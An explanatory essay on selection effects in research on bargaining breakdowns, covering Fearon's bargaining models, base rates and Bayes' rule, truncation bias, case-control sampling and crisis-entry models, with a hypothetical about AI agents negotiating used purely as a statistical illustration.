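# Selection Effects in Explaining Why Bargaining Breaks Down

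## What can a collection of failed negotiations show on its own?

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the factors that determine whether an observer sees a case also influence its outcome. In a dispute, two parties want incompatible things and could settle, concede or fight. Research on conflict is unusually exposed to selection effects because most disputes never reach a battlefield, a courtroom or a picket line, and the ones that do get there through the parties' own choices.

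A bargaining breakdown is a dispute that ends without agreement and at a cost to both sides, such as a war, trial, strike or failed deal. Scholars study breakdowns because they do damage and leave records. A sample that contains only breakdowns is a failure-only sample. The risk set contains every case in which a breakdown could have happened, whether or not it did. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) observes that the wars, revolutions and military threats in political scientists' data typically became cases because of choices individuals made earlier. When the factors behind those choices also influence the outcome, a scholar who ignores the choices can draw the wrong conclusion about what explains it.

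Someone who reads only about failed negotiations may misjudge how much resolve, private information or aggression contributed to the failures. An observer can easily confuse the three.

### The bargaining range and three causes of breakdown

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks the reader to imagine two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In whole dollars, these splits range from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

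In the general version, let x be the share of the prize that goes to party A, p the probability that A wins a fight, and cA and cB the costs of fighting to A and to its opponent B. If neither party minds risk, A prefers a settlement to a fight whenever x exceeds p − cA, and B prefers one whenever x is below p + cB. The bargaining range between these two points is cA + cB wide, so if fighting costs anything, there is a deal that both sides prefer to it. Fearon's result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. He doubts that many prizes are indivisible. Before the Franco-Prussian War, for example, two princes could in principle have taken turns on the Spanish throne, but convention and domestic politics ruled this out.

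Resolve is how strongly a party prefers fighting to conceding on the issue at stake. In Fearon's notation, it is part of the cost term, because cA measures A's losses relative to what A would gain by winning. Suppose A cares so much about the prize that the cost of fighting feels like $5 instead of $20. A fight is now worth $45 to A and still $30 to B, so both still do better with any split that gives A between $45 and $70. Resolve that is known to both sides changes the terms of the deal but does not by itself prevent one.

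Private information is what one side knows about its own strength, costs or resolve that the other side does not. If B mistakes a resolved A for an ordinary opponent and makes a final offer of $35, A will fight, although B would have done better to offer $50. Fearon adds a point that earlier writers tended to leave out, which is that ignorance alone cannot explain the fight, since A could simply tell B how much it cares. But an irresolute A would say the same thing to get a better offer, so B has reason to discount it. Private information about strength can also lead to a fight. If each side feels sure of winning and so values the fight at $80, no division of $100 satisfies both.

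Aggression is a taste for conflict itself, or a readiness to choose it when a settlement better for both sides is available. Fearon sets this possibility aside in half a sentence, saying that war is wasteful unless states enjoy fighting "as a consumption good". In the example, A's enjoyment of fighting eliminates the bargaining range only when it is worth at least $40 to A, the combined cost to the two sides. A weaker taste for fighting shifts the terms in A's favour, exactly as resolve does. A party can also be aggressive by turning down $50 when a fight is worth $30 to it.

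Fearon's account also includes the commitment problem, in which both sides like the deal but one of them will later have a reason to break it. An observer should consider this cause too, but resolve, private information and aggression are the easiest to mistake for each other from outside, because all three can leave the same record, in which B made an offer, A refused it, and they fought.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of deterrence, the use of threats to stop someone from acting. Scholars divide deterrence into two stages: general deterrence, which prevents a challenge from arising, and immediate deterrence, which makes a challenger back down after issuing one. Fearon's later article argues that researchers on both sides of a long debate mistakenly treated immediate deterrence as a small, testable version of general deterrence. A crisis enters the data only after general deterrence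 has failed, so a data set of crises may contain many immediate successes and still be a failure-only sample for general deterrence.

### From the share of failures to the risk of failure

Suppose a developer has pairs of AI agents negotiate with each other 1,000 times. Each complete run, whatever its outcome, is an episode. The agents fail to agree in 100 episodes, and someone who reads only those transcripts finds an opening threat in 60 of them. This doesn't show that threats make failure more likely, because opening threats may be just as common in the 900 episodes that ended in agreement.

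Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

P(threat | breakdown) = P(breakdown | threat) × P(threat) / P(breakdown)

The reader knows from the transcripts that the left-hand side, P(threat | breakdown), is 0.6. The question was about P(breakdown | threat), the risk of failure once somebody has made a threat. Calculating that risk also requires the overall breakdown rate and the share of all 1,000 episodes that contained a threat, neither of which is in the 100 transcripts.

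| Episodes with an opening threat | Breakdown rate with a threat | Breakdown rate without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 60 of 600, or 10% | 40 of 400, or 10% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 60 of 800, or 7.5% | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 60 of 200, or 30% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

The same 100 failures fit all three rows. Threats make no difference in the top row, go with a lower risk of breakdown in the middle row, and go with six times the risk in the last. By Bayes' rule, P(breakdown | threat) / P(breakdown) equals P(threat | breakdown) / P(threat), so threats go with a higher risk exactly when they are more common among the failures than among all episodes. In this example, threats appear in 60% of the failures, so they go with a higher risk only if they appear in fewer than 60% of all episodes. Reading another thousand transcripts of failed negotiations would estimate that 60% more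 precisely, but it would not show how common threats are among all episodes.

Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, traces this point to John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1843 how one could tell whether the west wind brings rain. Mill wrote that westerly winds blow about twice as often as easterly ones in England. Rain would therefore coincide with westerly winds about twice as often even if wind direction had no effect on it. Similarly, 80% of British men smoked in 1950, according to Kinlen (2005) in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*. A doctor on a lung cancer ward at that time would have met mostly smokers whether or not smoking caused the disease.

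Sekhon's own example, from the study of revolutions, shows how much the missing cases matter and how hard they are to count. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued from the revolutions in France, Russia and China that foreign military threats help cause revolutions. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, objected that Skocpol had picked countries because they had revolutions, and tested the claim on Latin American countries picked without regard to the outcome. She found seven serious defeats in war with no revolution afterwards, one defeat followed by a revolution (Bolivia, defeated in 1935, with a revolution in 1952), and two revolutions with no recent defeat before them. She took this as evidence against Skocpol's claim.

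Sekhon instead compared the risk of revolution with and without a defeat. After a defeat, the rate was 1 in 8. To find the rate without a defeat, he needed to count the times when nothing happened, so he divided the history of four quiet countries into twenty-year blocks. Comparing the roughly 34 uneventful blocks with the two revolutions gave a rate of about 1 in 18. Including every country's uneventful periods lowered it to about 1 in 34. On these figures revolution is more likely after a defeat, so Geddes's data weakly support Skocpol's claim if the claim is about probabilities. The support is weak because the 1 in 8 rests on Bolivia alone and the other rate depends on how uneventful time is divided into blocks. Sekhon says it is unclear how to test the difference for significance.

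He also warns that comparing two risks does not establish causation. Weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions, in which case the two rates would differ even if attacks had no effect. Similarly, if agents in the 1,000 episodes tend to open with threats when the bargaining range is already narrow, the gap between 30% and 5% would partly reflect the narrow range. Comparing rates within the risk set is therefore only the first step in a causal inquiry, and a sample of failures alone does not allow even that comparison.

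### Three kinds of sample selection

People use the word "selection" for several different problems, and some of them are harmless. Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, separates three, and a simple linear model is enough to follow him. Let Y be how badly a dispute ends, X the harshness of the opening threat, and ε everything else that matters, such as old grievances or a hot-headed negotiator:

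Y = Xβ + ε, with E[ε | X] = 0

The coefficient β is the effect of harsher threats. The condition on the right is that the other influences average to zero at every level of threat.

A researcher may select cases on an explanatory variable, for example by studying only disputes with harsh threats because those have good records. At any given X she still sees the full spread of outcomes, so the average of Y is still Xβ and her estimate of β is sound. If the same linear relationship holds at all values of X, her finding also applies to the mild threats she didn't study.

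Selection can also limit a finding's external validity, meaning how far it applies beyond the sample. Signorino's example is a drug trial with only male patients. The estimate may be right for men but wrong for women. A researcher can address this by restricting the claim to the people in the trial. Signorino suspects that this is why so many articles on war state that their results hold only for the given sample. Researchers give up little with this caveat, since the sample often consists of every recorded crisis over a century or more.

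Selection on the outcome is different, and that sentence gives no protection against it. Suppose the researcher sees a dispute only if it ended badly enough, which in the model means only if Y > 0. Since Y = Xβ + ε, a dispute enters the sample only when ε > −Xβ. The average ending among the disputes she sees is then

E[Y | X, Y > 0] = Xβ + E[ε | ε > −Xβ]

The last term is no longer zero, and it changes with X. When the threat was mild, a dispute needed a lot of bad luck or old hatred to end badly enough to enter the sample, so the mild-threat disputes in the sample have unusually large values of ε. Disputes with harsh threats could enter with almost any value of ε. Mild threats and bad background conditions are therefore correlated in the sample, although they were unrelated in the wider population. If a regression doesn't account for this correlation, its estimate of the effect of mild threats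 will include damage caused by the background conditions.

For example, let β be 1 and let ε follow a standard normal distribution. At X = −1, only disputes with ε above 1 enter the sample. Their average ε is 1.53, so their average Y is 0.53. The average Y is 0.80 at X = 0 and 1.29 at X = 1. Moving from the mildest to the harshest of these threats adds 2 to the severity of the ending, but in the truncated sample it appears to add only 0.76. Signorino notes that the heavier the truncation, the closer the estimate gets to zero and the less X appears to matter.

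As a description of such a sample, it is still true that the recorded breakdowns with harsher threats ended 0.76 worse on average. But if the opening threat in any one of these disputes were two units harsher and its background stayed the same, its ending would be 2 worse. The estimate of 0.76 is therefore wrong about the effect of threats even for the disputes in the sample, and limiting the conclusion to those disputes does not correct it.

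*Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney 1996) makes the same argument with a graph of invented data on regional governments, plotting the strength of civic life against government performance. Across all the governments, each extra point of civic life goes with 0.77 points of performance. Among those that score 120 or more for performance, on a scale running to 200, the slope falls to 0.18. The paper then compares two governments from this upper group, one near its bottom and one near its top. Both lie equally far above the line fitted to all the governments, so their difference in civic life accounts for nearly all of their difference in performance. Someone who looked only at the upper group would conclude that civic life has little to do with it. A specialist who wants to understand only high performers therefore still needs to study low performers.

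A narrow sample also distorts findings in a second way, which Collier and Mahoney consider an important part of the risk for case-study researchers. Cases with extreme outcomes tend to have something unusual about them, and a careful investigator will find it and may mistake it for a general explanation. They suspect this happened to Michael Porter, whose *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* studied ten countries that were all strong or rising traders and concluded that each nation's problems and remedies are unique. The factors that make whole economies competitive were unlikely to stand out because all ten countries had them. The equivalent mistake with negotiations would be to study a hundred breakdowns, find a different quarrel in each, and miss a cause they all shared.

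This argument has limits. With several explanatory variables, the bias usually shrinks the estimates, but not always. The comparison also assumes that the same causes operate across all the cases. If wars come about through processes that have no counterpart in disputes that fizzle out, adding those disputes makes the causes of war harder to identify. Collier and Mahoney accept that in that case a researcher may reasonably keep to the narrower set and accept some bias.

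The problem also depends on whether the failures differ in degree. Truncation bias needs an outcome that varies within the sample, such as the length of a strike or the number of dead. If every case is recorded only as "breakdown", there is no slope to underestimate, and the difficulty is the missing base rate from the 1,000 episodes. Collier and Mahoney distinguish these two problems and criticize the political scientists King, Keohane and Verba for conflating them. Those three had claimed that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about causes from a sample with a single outcome, which seems too strong.

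### What failures can establish

A single well-documented breakdown can prove that a mechanism is possible. Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 in this way. According to the histories he cites, many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and the Japanese army's deliberate secrecy may have contributed to this. The British, who were Japan's allies, had a better idea of what the army could do. The case shows that a government can have private information about its strength and conceal it, even with a great deal at stake. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Fearon claims only that his mechanisms are "empirically plausible".

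Failures can also refute a claim that some condition is necessary. The 40 breakdowns without an opening threat refute the claim that no negotiation breaks down without one. Settled episodes have no bearing on that claim because it is only about breakdowns, so a failure-only sample is the right place to test it. Similarly, Geddes's two revolutions without a recent defeat, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, refute the claim that revolution requires foreign threat.

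The refutation depends on reading the cases correctly. As Sekhon points out, methods that eliminate a cause after one contrary case leave no room for measurement error. If a coder overlooked a threat, the case would wrongly count as one without a threat. Passing the test may also mean little. Suppose all 100 breakdowns had contained a threat. If 99% of all episodes open with a threat, 100 randomly chosen episodes would all contain one more than a third of the time. Every failed negotiation also had at least two parties, which nobody would call a cause of the failure. We can't judge whether a feature shared by all failures is interesting without knowing how common it is in other negotiations.

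Failed negotiations can show much more when some successful ones are added for comparison. Epidemiologists developed this approach to study rare diseases. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* describes two German-language studies, from 1939 and 1943, that compared the smoking histories of adults with lung cancer with those of people free of cancer. This design, the case-control study, deliberately samples on the outcome. It avoids the problem of studying only one outcome because it includes both, and the researcher can know the rate at which she sampled each.

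In the last row of the table, for example, where 200 episodes had threats, a researcher could keep all 100 breakdowns and draw a random tenth of the 900 settlements. On average, the 90 sampled settlements would include 14 with a threat and 76 without. Among the breakdowns, 60 had a threat and 40 did not. Dividing 60/40 by 14/76 gives an odds ratio of about 8.1. All 1,000 episodes would give the same figure, but the sample requires only 190 transcripts. An odds ratio always lies further from 1 than the ratio of the risks, which is 6 here, but the two are close when breakdowns are rare.

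The risks themselves can then be calculated from the sampling rate. Each sampled settlement represents ten, so the 14 and 76 become 140 and 760, and the breakdown rates are 60 in 200 and 40 in 800, or 30% and 5%. In a logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, the same adjustment means subtracting the logarithm of 10 from the constant term, while the coefficient on threats needs no correction. King and Zeng's *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (2001) brought these methods to the study of war. It also corrected logistic regression's tendency to underestimate the probability of rare events, and found that the corrections could change estimated risks by as much as some of the effects scholars had reported.

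The weak point is the choice of comparison cases, because the researcher must select settlements without regard to whether they contained a threat. If settled disputes with threats are twice as likely to get into the archive because they made the newspapers, the 14 becomes 28 and the odds ratio drops from 8.1 to 4.1. She could not detect this error from the sample alone. The choice also matters for small qualitative comparisons. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated different rules for picking cases and found that some lead to valid causal conclusions much more reliably than others. A researcher who cannot draw settlements at random may try to model how cases got into the data with a separate selection equation, but this method has its own problems.

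### The case for studying failures closely

Studying breakdowns closely is still useful. Collier and Mahoney point out that when scholars know little about an outcome, one or two cases examined in depth may teach them more than a broad survey designed without enough knowledge to measure the right things. Someone has to notice that threats might matter before anyone can count them in negotiations that settled. An investigator with a full transcript can also check the order of events, and can rule out a threat as the reason the agents stopped making offers if they stopped before it arrived.

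Many researchers want to explain individual cases. Mahoney and Goertz describe qualitative scholars as doing this by working back from an effect to its causes, while statistical scholars estimate the average effect of a cause. Someone who wants to know why war came in 1914 has no obvious use for an average. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, treats comparing actual cases and arguing from counterfactuals as two strategies for testing a causal claim. A scholar with only one case can still use the second. She asks whether the war would have come without the supposed cause, and argues for an answer from what she knows of the people and their plans.

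The dispute over deterrence studies shows the limits of these defences. Alexander George and Richard Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974) is a long set of case studies, nearly all of deterrence failures. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, admired such work as history but denied that it could show the theory of rational deterrence to be wrong, as several authors had claimed. George and Smoke replied that they had wanted to explain why failures take different forms, with one challenger presenting a fait accompli while another makes a limited probe or applies controlled pressure. Collier and Mahoney consider this a fair aim and the book excellent, but they note that George and Smoke also claim, at a couple of points, that the cases show the theory to be oversimplified. The missing successes matter for that claim, because deterrence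 failures are where one would expect to find unusual complications even if the theory were right in general.

Seawright reports that scholars disputed the early selection-bias criticisms by Geddes and by King, Keohane and Verba, and that the literature on qualitative methods no longer gives those criticisms sustained attention. To the extent that the dispute was about the purpose of case studies, the defenders of case studies had a point. But within-case evidence does not supply the missing cases. Collier and Mahoney, who are sympathetic to such evidence, conclude that it yields real insight into particular cases but cannot correct selection bias.

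Even the explanation of a single breakdown depends on the cases missing from the collection. Suppose for simplicity that threats had been assigned at random in the earlier example, which had 60 failed episodes with threats. If 200 episodes had threats and the breakdown rate without them was 5%, about 10 of the 200 would have failed anyway, so the threat contributed to at least 50 of the 60 failures. An investigator who blames the threat in any one of them will usually be right. If 600 episodes had threats and the rate without them was 10%, about 60 would have failed anyway, so threats caused no net increase in breakdowns. If 800 had threats and the rate without them was 20%, about 160 would have failed anyway, so threats prevented roughly 100 breakdowns on balance.

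## How do the parties' own choices decide which disputes end in conflict?

The calculation of how many breakdowns a threat had caused assumed that threats were assigned at random. Real parties choose when to threaten, how much to demand and when to give way, based partly on what they expect the other side to do. Each choice keeps some disputes from reaching conflict and lets others continue toward it. This sorting can happen both when a party makes an offer and earlier, when a party decides whether to start a dispute. A small model of each stage shows what kind of dispute is left at the end.

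### Selection at the offer

In Fearon's 1995 bargaining model, A and B bargain over a prize worth 1. Both sides know A's chance of winning, p, and its cost of fighting, cA, but only B knows its own cost, cB. A knows that cB is equally likely to be any value between 0 and C. A demands a share x, leaving 1 − x for B, and B either accepts or fights. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) solves this game for one set of numbers, and the same steps give the general answer.

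B expects 1 − p − cB from a fight, so B accepts whenever cB is at least x − p. Let d stand for x − p, the amount by which A's demand exceeds its chance of winning. B fights if cB is below d, which happens with probability d/C. A's expected payoff is therefore

(d/C)(p − cA) + (1 − d/C)(p + d) = p + d − d(d + cA)/C

A larger d brings A more if B accepts and makes it likelier that B will not. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the two effects balance, d = (C − cA)/2. It follows that

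A's best demand = p + (C − cA)/2

risk of breakdown = (C − cA)/(2C)

If cA is as large as C or larger, A demands only p and every B accepts.

With C = 0.4 and cA = 0.1, A asks for 0.15 more than its chance of winning, p, and 37.5% of disputes end in a fight. A knowingly takes this risk because, even after counting the fights, it gets about 0.056 more on average than if it demanded exactly p, which every B would accept.

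The B's with costs below 0.15 fight, and the rest settle. Those who fight have an average cost of 0.075, compared with 0.275 for those who settle and 0.2 for all B's. A B with the average cost of 0.2 would accept A's demand. A makes the same demand of every B, so the B's own responses determine which of them fight.

A's strength does not appear in the formula for the risk. If p is 0.3, A demands 0.45, and if p is 0.7, it demands 0.85, but 37.5% of disputes break down either way. Someone who compared breakdown rates would find that military strength made no difference, although it moves the settlement by 40% of the prize. (This stops being true when p is above 0.85, because A cannot demand more than everything. The risk then falls as p rises.)

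In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that rational parties adjust their offers to whatever they know about each other's strength and resolve, so what leads to war must be something they did not know. In a statistical model, such causes fall into the error term, which stands for everything the explanatory variables leave out. Gartzke concluded that researchers can identify many pairs of states with no reason to fight, but that among the pairs that might fight, they will do little better than chance at picking those that will. Each set of wars has a "shadow sample" of disputes that looked the same beforehand and ended peacefully, so on this view researchers cannot use what they could observe beforehand to explain why one particular crisis led to war.

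Gartzke's worked example put the chance of war at exactly 50%, but Coletta and Gartzke later found that this was a mistake. The original proof assumed that A would aim its demand at the average B, and it ignored A's own cost if B refused. In the example, the prize is $100 and A's cost is $20, so the correct risk is 1/2 − 10/C, where C is the upper limit on B's cost. The risk is 25% if C is $40 and 30% if C is $50, the highest limit the example allows. The correction matters because the 50% was meant to be a benchmark. Researchers could have gathered many crises that met the conditions for war and checked whether about half ended in war. Coletta and Gartzke point out that researchers can't tell what rate the theory predicts without knowing A's cost and how B's costs are distributed.

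The correct formula also shows that Gartzke's general claim is too strong. Both sides know cA, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the risk of breakdown from 37.5% to 25%. Adding 0.1 to every B's cost, so that costs run from 0.1 to 0.5, has the same effect. Strength affects only how the parties divide the prize, so A can fully account for it in the offer. The costs of fighting affect how much A loses when a deal fails, and A takes fewer chances when it has more to lose. Known facts can therefore change how often disputes break down, but they cannot show which of two disputes that share them will do so, because that depends on B's private cost.

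### Selection at entry

The offer model begins with a dispute already under way, so it leaves out the decision to start one. According to Fearon, James Morrow's 1989 model, in which states exchange offers and counteroffers, was the first crisis bargaining game to reveal a selection effect. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) works out what happens when states exchange threats instead.

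His game has four steps. A challenger either threatens a defender or leaves things as they are. If the challenger makes a threat, the defender either mobilises (which stands for any public show of resistance) or does nothing. The challenger then acts on its threat or drops it. If the challenger acts, the defender fights or concedes. The payoffs below are measured against leaving things as they are.

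| How the crisis ends | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Defender does nothing, challenger drops the threat | −z | z |
| Defender does nothing, then concedes | aC | −aD |
| Defender does nothing at first, then fights | wC | wD |
| Defender mobilises, challenger drops the threat | −rC | rD |
| Defender mobilises, then concedes | aC + rC | −aD − rD |
| Defender mobilises, then fights | wC − m | wD + m |

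The a terms are what the issue is worth to each side, the w terms are what each side expects from a war, and m is the military advantage the defender gains by preparing. The term z is the small penalty a challenger suffers for dropping a threat that nobody resisted. The r terms are audience costs, the penalties leaders suffer at home for making a threat and then backing down. Audience costs make a threat informative, because a leader who does not intend to fight has more to fear from backing down.

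If each side knew all of these values, a defender's counterthreat would never work, because the challenger would foresee it and would threaten only if it expected the defender to give in or was itself prepared to fight. Fearon therefore makes each side's war value private. The challenger's lies anywhere between −j and aC, and the defender's anywhere between −k and 0. A defender prefers fighting to conceding if its war value is above −aD. The probability of this is aD/k, which measures how willing to fight the defender appears before the crisis begins.

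A simplified version of Fearon's game shows how the sorting works. Suppose a challenger meets resistance with a fixed probability q, and a defender who resists will fight if pressed. The challenger gains 1 if the defender doesn't resist, loses 1 if it backs down, and gets 0 if it never challenges. Its value for war, w, is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 1. These numbers correspond to aC = 1, rC = 1, j = 2 and m = 0 in the original game.

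A challenger who meets resistance fights if w is above −1, since backing down costs 1. Before challenging, it therefore expects

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (w or −1, whichever is larger)

When the chance of resistance, q, is 0.3, even a challenger who would always back down expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so everyone challenges. Of those who meet resistance, 67% fight because their payoff from fighting, w, is above −1. When q is 0.8, a challenger who would back down expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and stays out. One who would fight expects 0.2 + 0.8w, which is positive only if w is above −0.25. Only 42% of potential challengers have a w that high, and all of them fight if they meet resistance.

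| Out of 300 potential challengers | q = 0.3 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 300 | 125 |
| Get what they want without resistance | 210 | 25 |
| Meet resistance and back down | 30 | 0 |
| Meet resistance and fight | 60 | 100 |
| Average war value of all 300 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average war value of those who fight | 0 | 0.375 |

The two populations of potential challengers are identical and only the chance of resistance differs, yet the average war value among those who fight rises from 0 to 0.375.

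General deterrence prevents no challenges to the softer defenders in the first column and 175 to the firmer ones in the second. Immediate deterrence works in 30 of 90 attempts in the first column and in none of 100 in the second. Someone who studied only the crises in which the defender resisted would think that a reputation for firmness was useless, or even that it provoked wars. She would miss the benefit because she left out the cases in which challengers got their way without a fight, which happened 210 times against the softer defenders and 25 times against the firmer ones.

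The firmer defenders fight more often in this example, 100 times instead of 60. The number of fights rises with q until q reaches 0.5 and then stays at 100, because above that point each increase in resistance deters just enough challengers to offset it. This exact offset depends on the example's simple numbers and wouldn't hold in general.

The fixed q also leaves out the defender's reasoning, which Fearon's full game includes. A defender has good reason to bluff if it suspects that the challenger is only probing for an easy gain, but not if the challenger is determined, because the bluff would probably end in a humiliating retreat. So in crises where a show of force is less likely to work, it is a better sign that the defender will fight. Fearon compares a crisis to a filter in which less motivated states are more likely to drop out at each stage. In his game, the chance that a challenger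 presses on after the defender has mobilised never falls as aD/k rises, and in some ranges it goes up. A more general version of the game, which allows any distribution of war values, gives the same pattern. When a state becomes more likely to have a high war value, its opponent is less likely to escalate, but an opponent that does escalate is also less likely to back down.

### Evidence from before the crisis and evidence from during it

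These results mean that the same kind of fact can have opposite effects depending on when the challenger learns it. An alliance between the defender and the threatened state is an ex ante indicator, meaning evidence available before the challenge. It suggests that the defender will probably fight, so it discourages less determined challengers, and those who challenge anyway are on average harder to deter. Fearon therefore predicts that ex ante signs of the defender's strong interest will be associated with success in general deterrence and failure in immediate deterrence. An ex post indicator emerges only during the crisis, so it could not have influenced the decision to challenge. If the defender turns out to care more than expected, some challengers will reconsider, so ex post signs of a strong interest should be associated with success in immediate deterrence.

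To see the difference in the entry model, suppose the defenders in the population with q = 0.8 have reinforcements that would lower every challenger's war value by 1.

| Reinforcements | Challenge | Meet resistance | Back down | Fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Revealed after the challenge | 125 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Known beforehand | 25 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

When the reinforcements come as a surprise, 20 of the 100 challengers who meet resistance back down. When everyone knows about them beforehand, only 25 parties challenge, and all 20 who meet resistance fight. Reinforcements known in advance prevent 100 challenges and 80 fights, but a study of immediate deterrence would find that they never worked and that surprise reinforcements worked a fifth of the time.

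Fearon predicts that immediate deterrence will tend to succeed when the defender's military superiority is visible in advance. The reasoning above would suggest the opposite, but it leaves out that challengers also choose what to challenge. A weak state is unlikely to threaten a vital interest of a much stronger one. It is more likely to threaten something marginal, such as a distant territory that the stronger state may not think worth a war. If the stronger state then makes a costly show of force, the challenger learns that it guessed wrong and often withdraws.

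The usual theory also predicts that threats by stronger defenders succeed more often, but for a different reason. In that account, the challenger realises its military inferiority only after making the threat, which is odd if the inferiority was visible all along. Because both explanations predict a correlation between strength and success, a researcher has to look at what the challengers were asking for to choose between them. Fearon's four-step game does not include the choice of issue, so he infers its effect by comparing outcomes at different stakes. He reports that the prediction holds when he adds the choice to a version in which only the defender has private information, and that the version with uncertainty on both sides is more complicated.

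The history of a rivalry is ex ante evidence too. If two states have already been through a crisis in which one threatened and the other resisted, both have shown that they will take risks over some issue. A challenger who starts another crisis expects resistance and has decided to go ahead anyway. Fearon therefore predicts that immediate deterrence will fail more often between old adversaries. His game covers only one crisis, so it cannot capture how states might behave differently in their first crisis if they expect to meet again, but he notes that a model of repeated crises, also by Morrow, supports the prediction.

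Fearon states that a more credible threat would make the challenger in a given crisis more likely to back down, if everything else stayed the same. Credible threats are associated with failed deterrence only when one compares different crises, because the crises with credible defenders also have more determined challengers. He tested the predictions on 58 historical crises.

### How the fights mislead an observer

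In these two models, someone who saw only the fights could measure everything about them correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions about resolve, uncertainty and aggression.

Researchers can misjudge resolve by treating the parties who fought as typical. The B's who fought over A's offer had an average cost of 0.075, less than half the average for all B's. If A learned about its opponents only from past fights, and so assumed that B's generally had a cost of about 0.075, it would demand p + 0.075, half the premium it could profitably ask for. It would have fewer fights but get less in all the disputes that would have settled anyway. The same error can affect comparisons over time. If the chance of resistance rose from 0.3 to 0.8 between two decades, the challengers in the second decade's wars would look much more determined, and a historian might try to explain why states had become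 more resolved even though their resolve hadn't changed.

Uncertainty is easy to overlook because it is present in every breakdown. In the offer model, every A that ended up in a fight was unsure of B's cost, so uncertainty doesn't vary across breakdowns. Adding the settled disputes to the sample doesn't help in this case, because the A's that reached a deal were just as uncertain.

The effect appears only when the amount of uncertainty varies. Suppose B's cost ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 instead of from 0 to 0.4. The average would still be 0.2, so Bs would be just as resolved on average, but A would know more about each one. A's best demand would now be p + 0.1, which every B would accept. Halving the range of possible costs therefore reduces the breakdown rate from 37.5% to zero. A researcher could detect this effect only by comparing disputes in which the parties knew more about each other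 with disputes in which they knew less.

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because seeing that B was willing to fight can lead researchers to explain the fight by B's resolve. Gartzke warns that inferring resolve from behaviour in this way is circular. The explanation is also incomplete, because B's resolve would only have changed the terms of the deal if A had known about it beforehand.

Observers can mistake an effect of the conditions of entry for aggression in the parties' character. In the entry model, no challenger who met resistance from a firm defender backed down, and 80% of those who fought preferred war to the status quo. Against softer defenders, a third of the challengers who met resistance backed down, and only half of those who fought preferred war to the status quo. The first group looks more warlike because firm defenders had deterred less warlike challengers from entering.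 Both groups came from the same population, in which a third preferred war.

The model allows for aggression. A party could place a high value on war because it has good prospects of winning, cares strongly about the issue, faces low costs or enjoys fighting, and the model does not distinguish between these reasons. But it shows that a difference between two sets of fights need not reflect a difference in aggression. To look for a difference in aggression, a researcher would have to compare challengers who faced the same chance of resistance, or find out who had considered a challenge and decided against it.

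The offer model can make A look aggressive in a similar way. A makes the same demand in every dispute because it does better on average that way than by asking for p, the safe option. B accepts the demand in 62.5% of disputes. The breakdowns are the cases where A demanded more than B would accept, so on their own they suggest a party that keeps overreaching. A is greedy in the ordinary sense, but this is different from a taste for conflict, since A would always rather have its demand accepted than fight.

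### Does the pattern depend on the rules of the game?

In both models the parties move in a fixed order and have few options. Real negotiators can haggle, bring in a mediator, stall, or walk out and come back, and small changes in the rules can greatly change the outcome of a bargaining game. In *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Banks (1990) therefore looked for results that hold under any rules. He showed that when only one party has private information, the more that party expects to gain from war, the likelier war is and the more the party gets from a settlement. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) extended the analysis to disputes where both sides have private information and found that only part of Banks's result carries over.

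The method is to ask what would happen if a party behaved as though its costs were different from what they are. In equilibrium, nobody can gain by doing so. Take a party that wins with known probability p, and compare a low cost c with a higher cost c′. Let π(c) be the chance of war for a party that behaves as one with cost c does, and let V(c) be what it can expect from settlements, weighted by how likely they are. If the low-cost party does not gain by imitating the high-cost one, then

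V(c) + π(c)(p − c) ≥ V(c′) + π(c′)(p − c)

and if the high-cost party does not gain by imitating the low-cost one, then

V(c′) + π(c′)(p − c′) ≥ V(c) + π(c)(p − c′)

Adding the two lines cancels the V terms and leaves (c′ − c)(π(c) − π(c′)) ≥ 0. Since c′ is larger than c, π(c) must be at least as large as π(c′). So when the private information is about costs, a more resolved party, meaning one with lower costs of war, is at least as likely to end up fighting as a less resolved one. This holds under any bargaining rules, including ultimatums, alternating offers and mediation.

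How often the parties fight does depend on the bargaining rules. The result allows the two probabilities to be equal, and both may be zero. Fey and Ramsay show that when both sides know p and are unsure only about costs, some games never end in war. In the offer model, for instance, a rule dividing the prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning would satisfy every A and every B, because both save the cost of fighting. The division doesn't depend on what the parties say about their costs, so they have no reason to exaggerate. The 37.5% breakdown rate arises because A may make a take-it-or-leave-it demand and can profit from one that B might reject.

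Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. If each side has private information about who would win, they have no agreed p on which to base a division, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Fey and Ramsay show that when the losses from fighting are small enough, every game in which the parties may refuse a settlement carries some risk of war. An outside party can remove this risk by paying a subsidy. Two sets of breakdowns could therefore both come from private information but need different remedies, since a change in procedure would be enough for only one of them.

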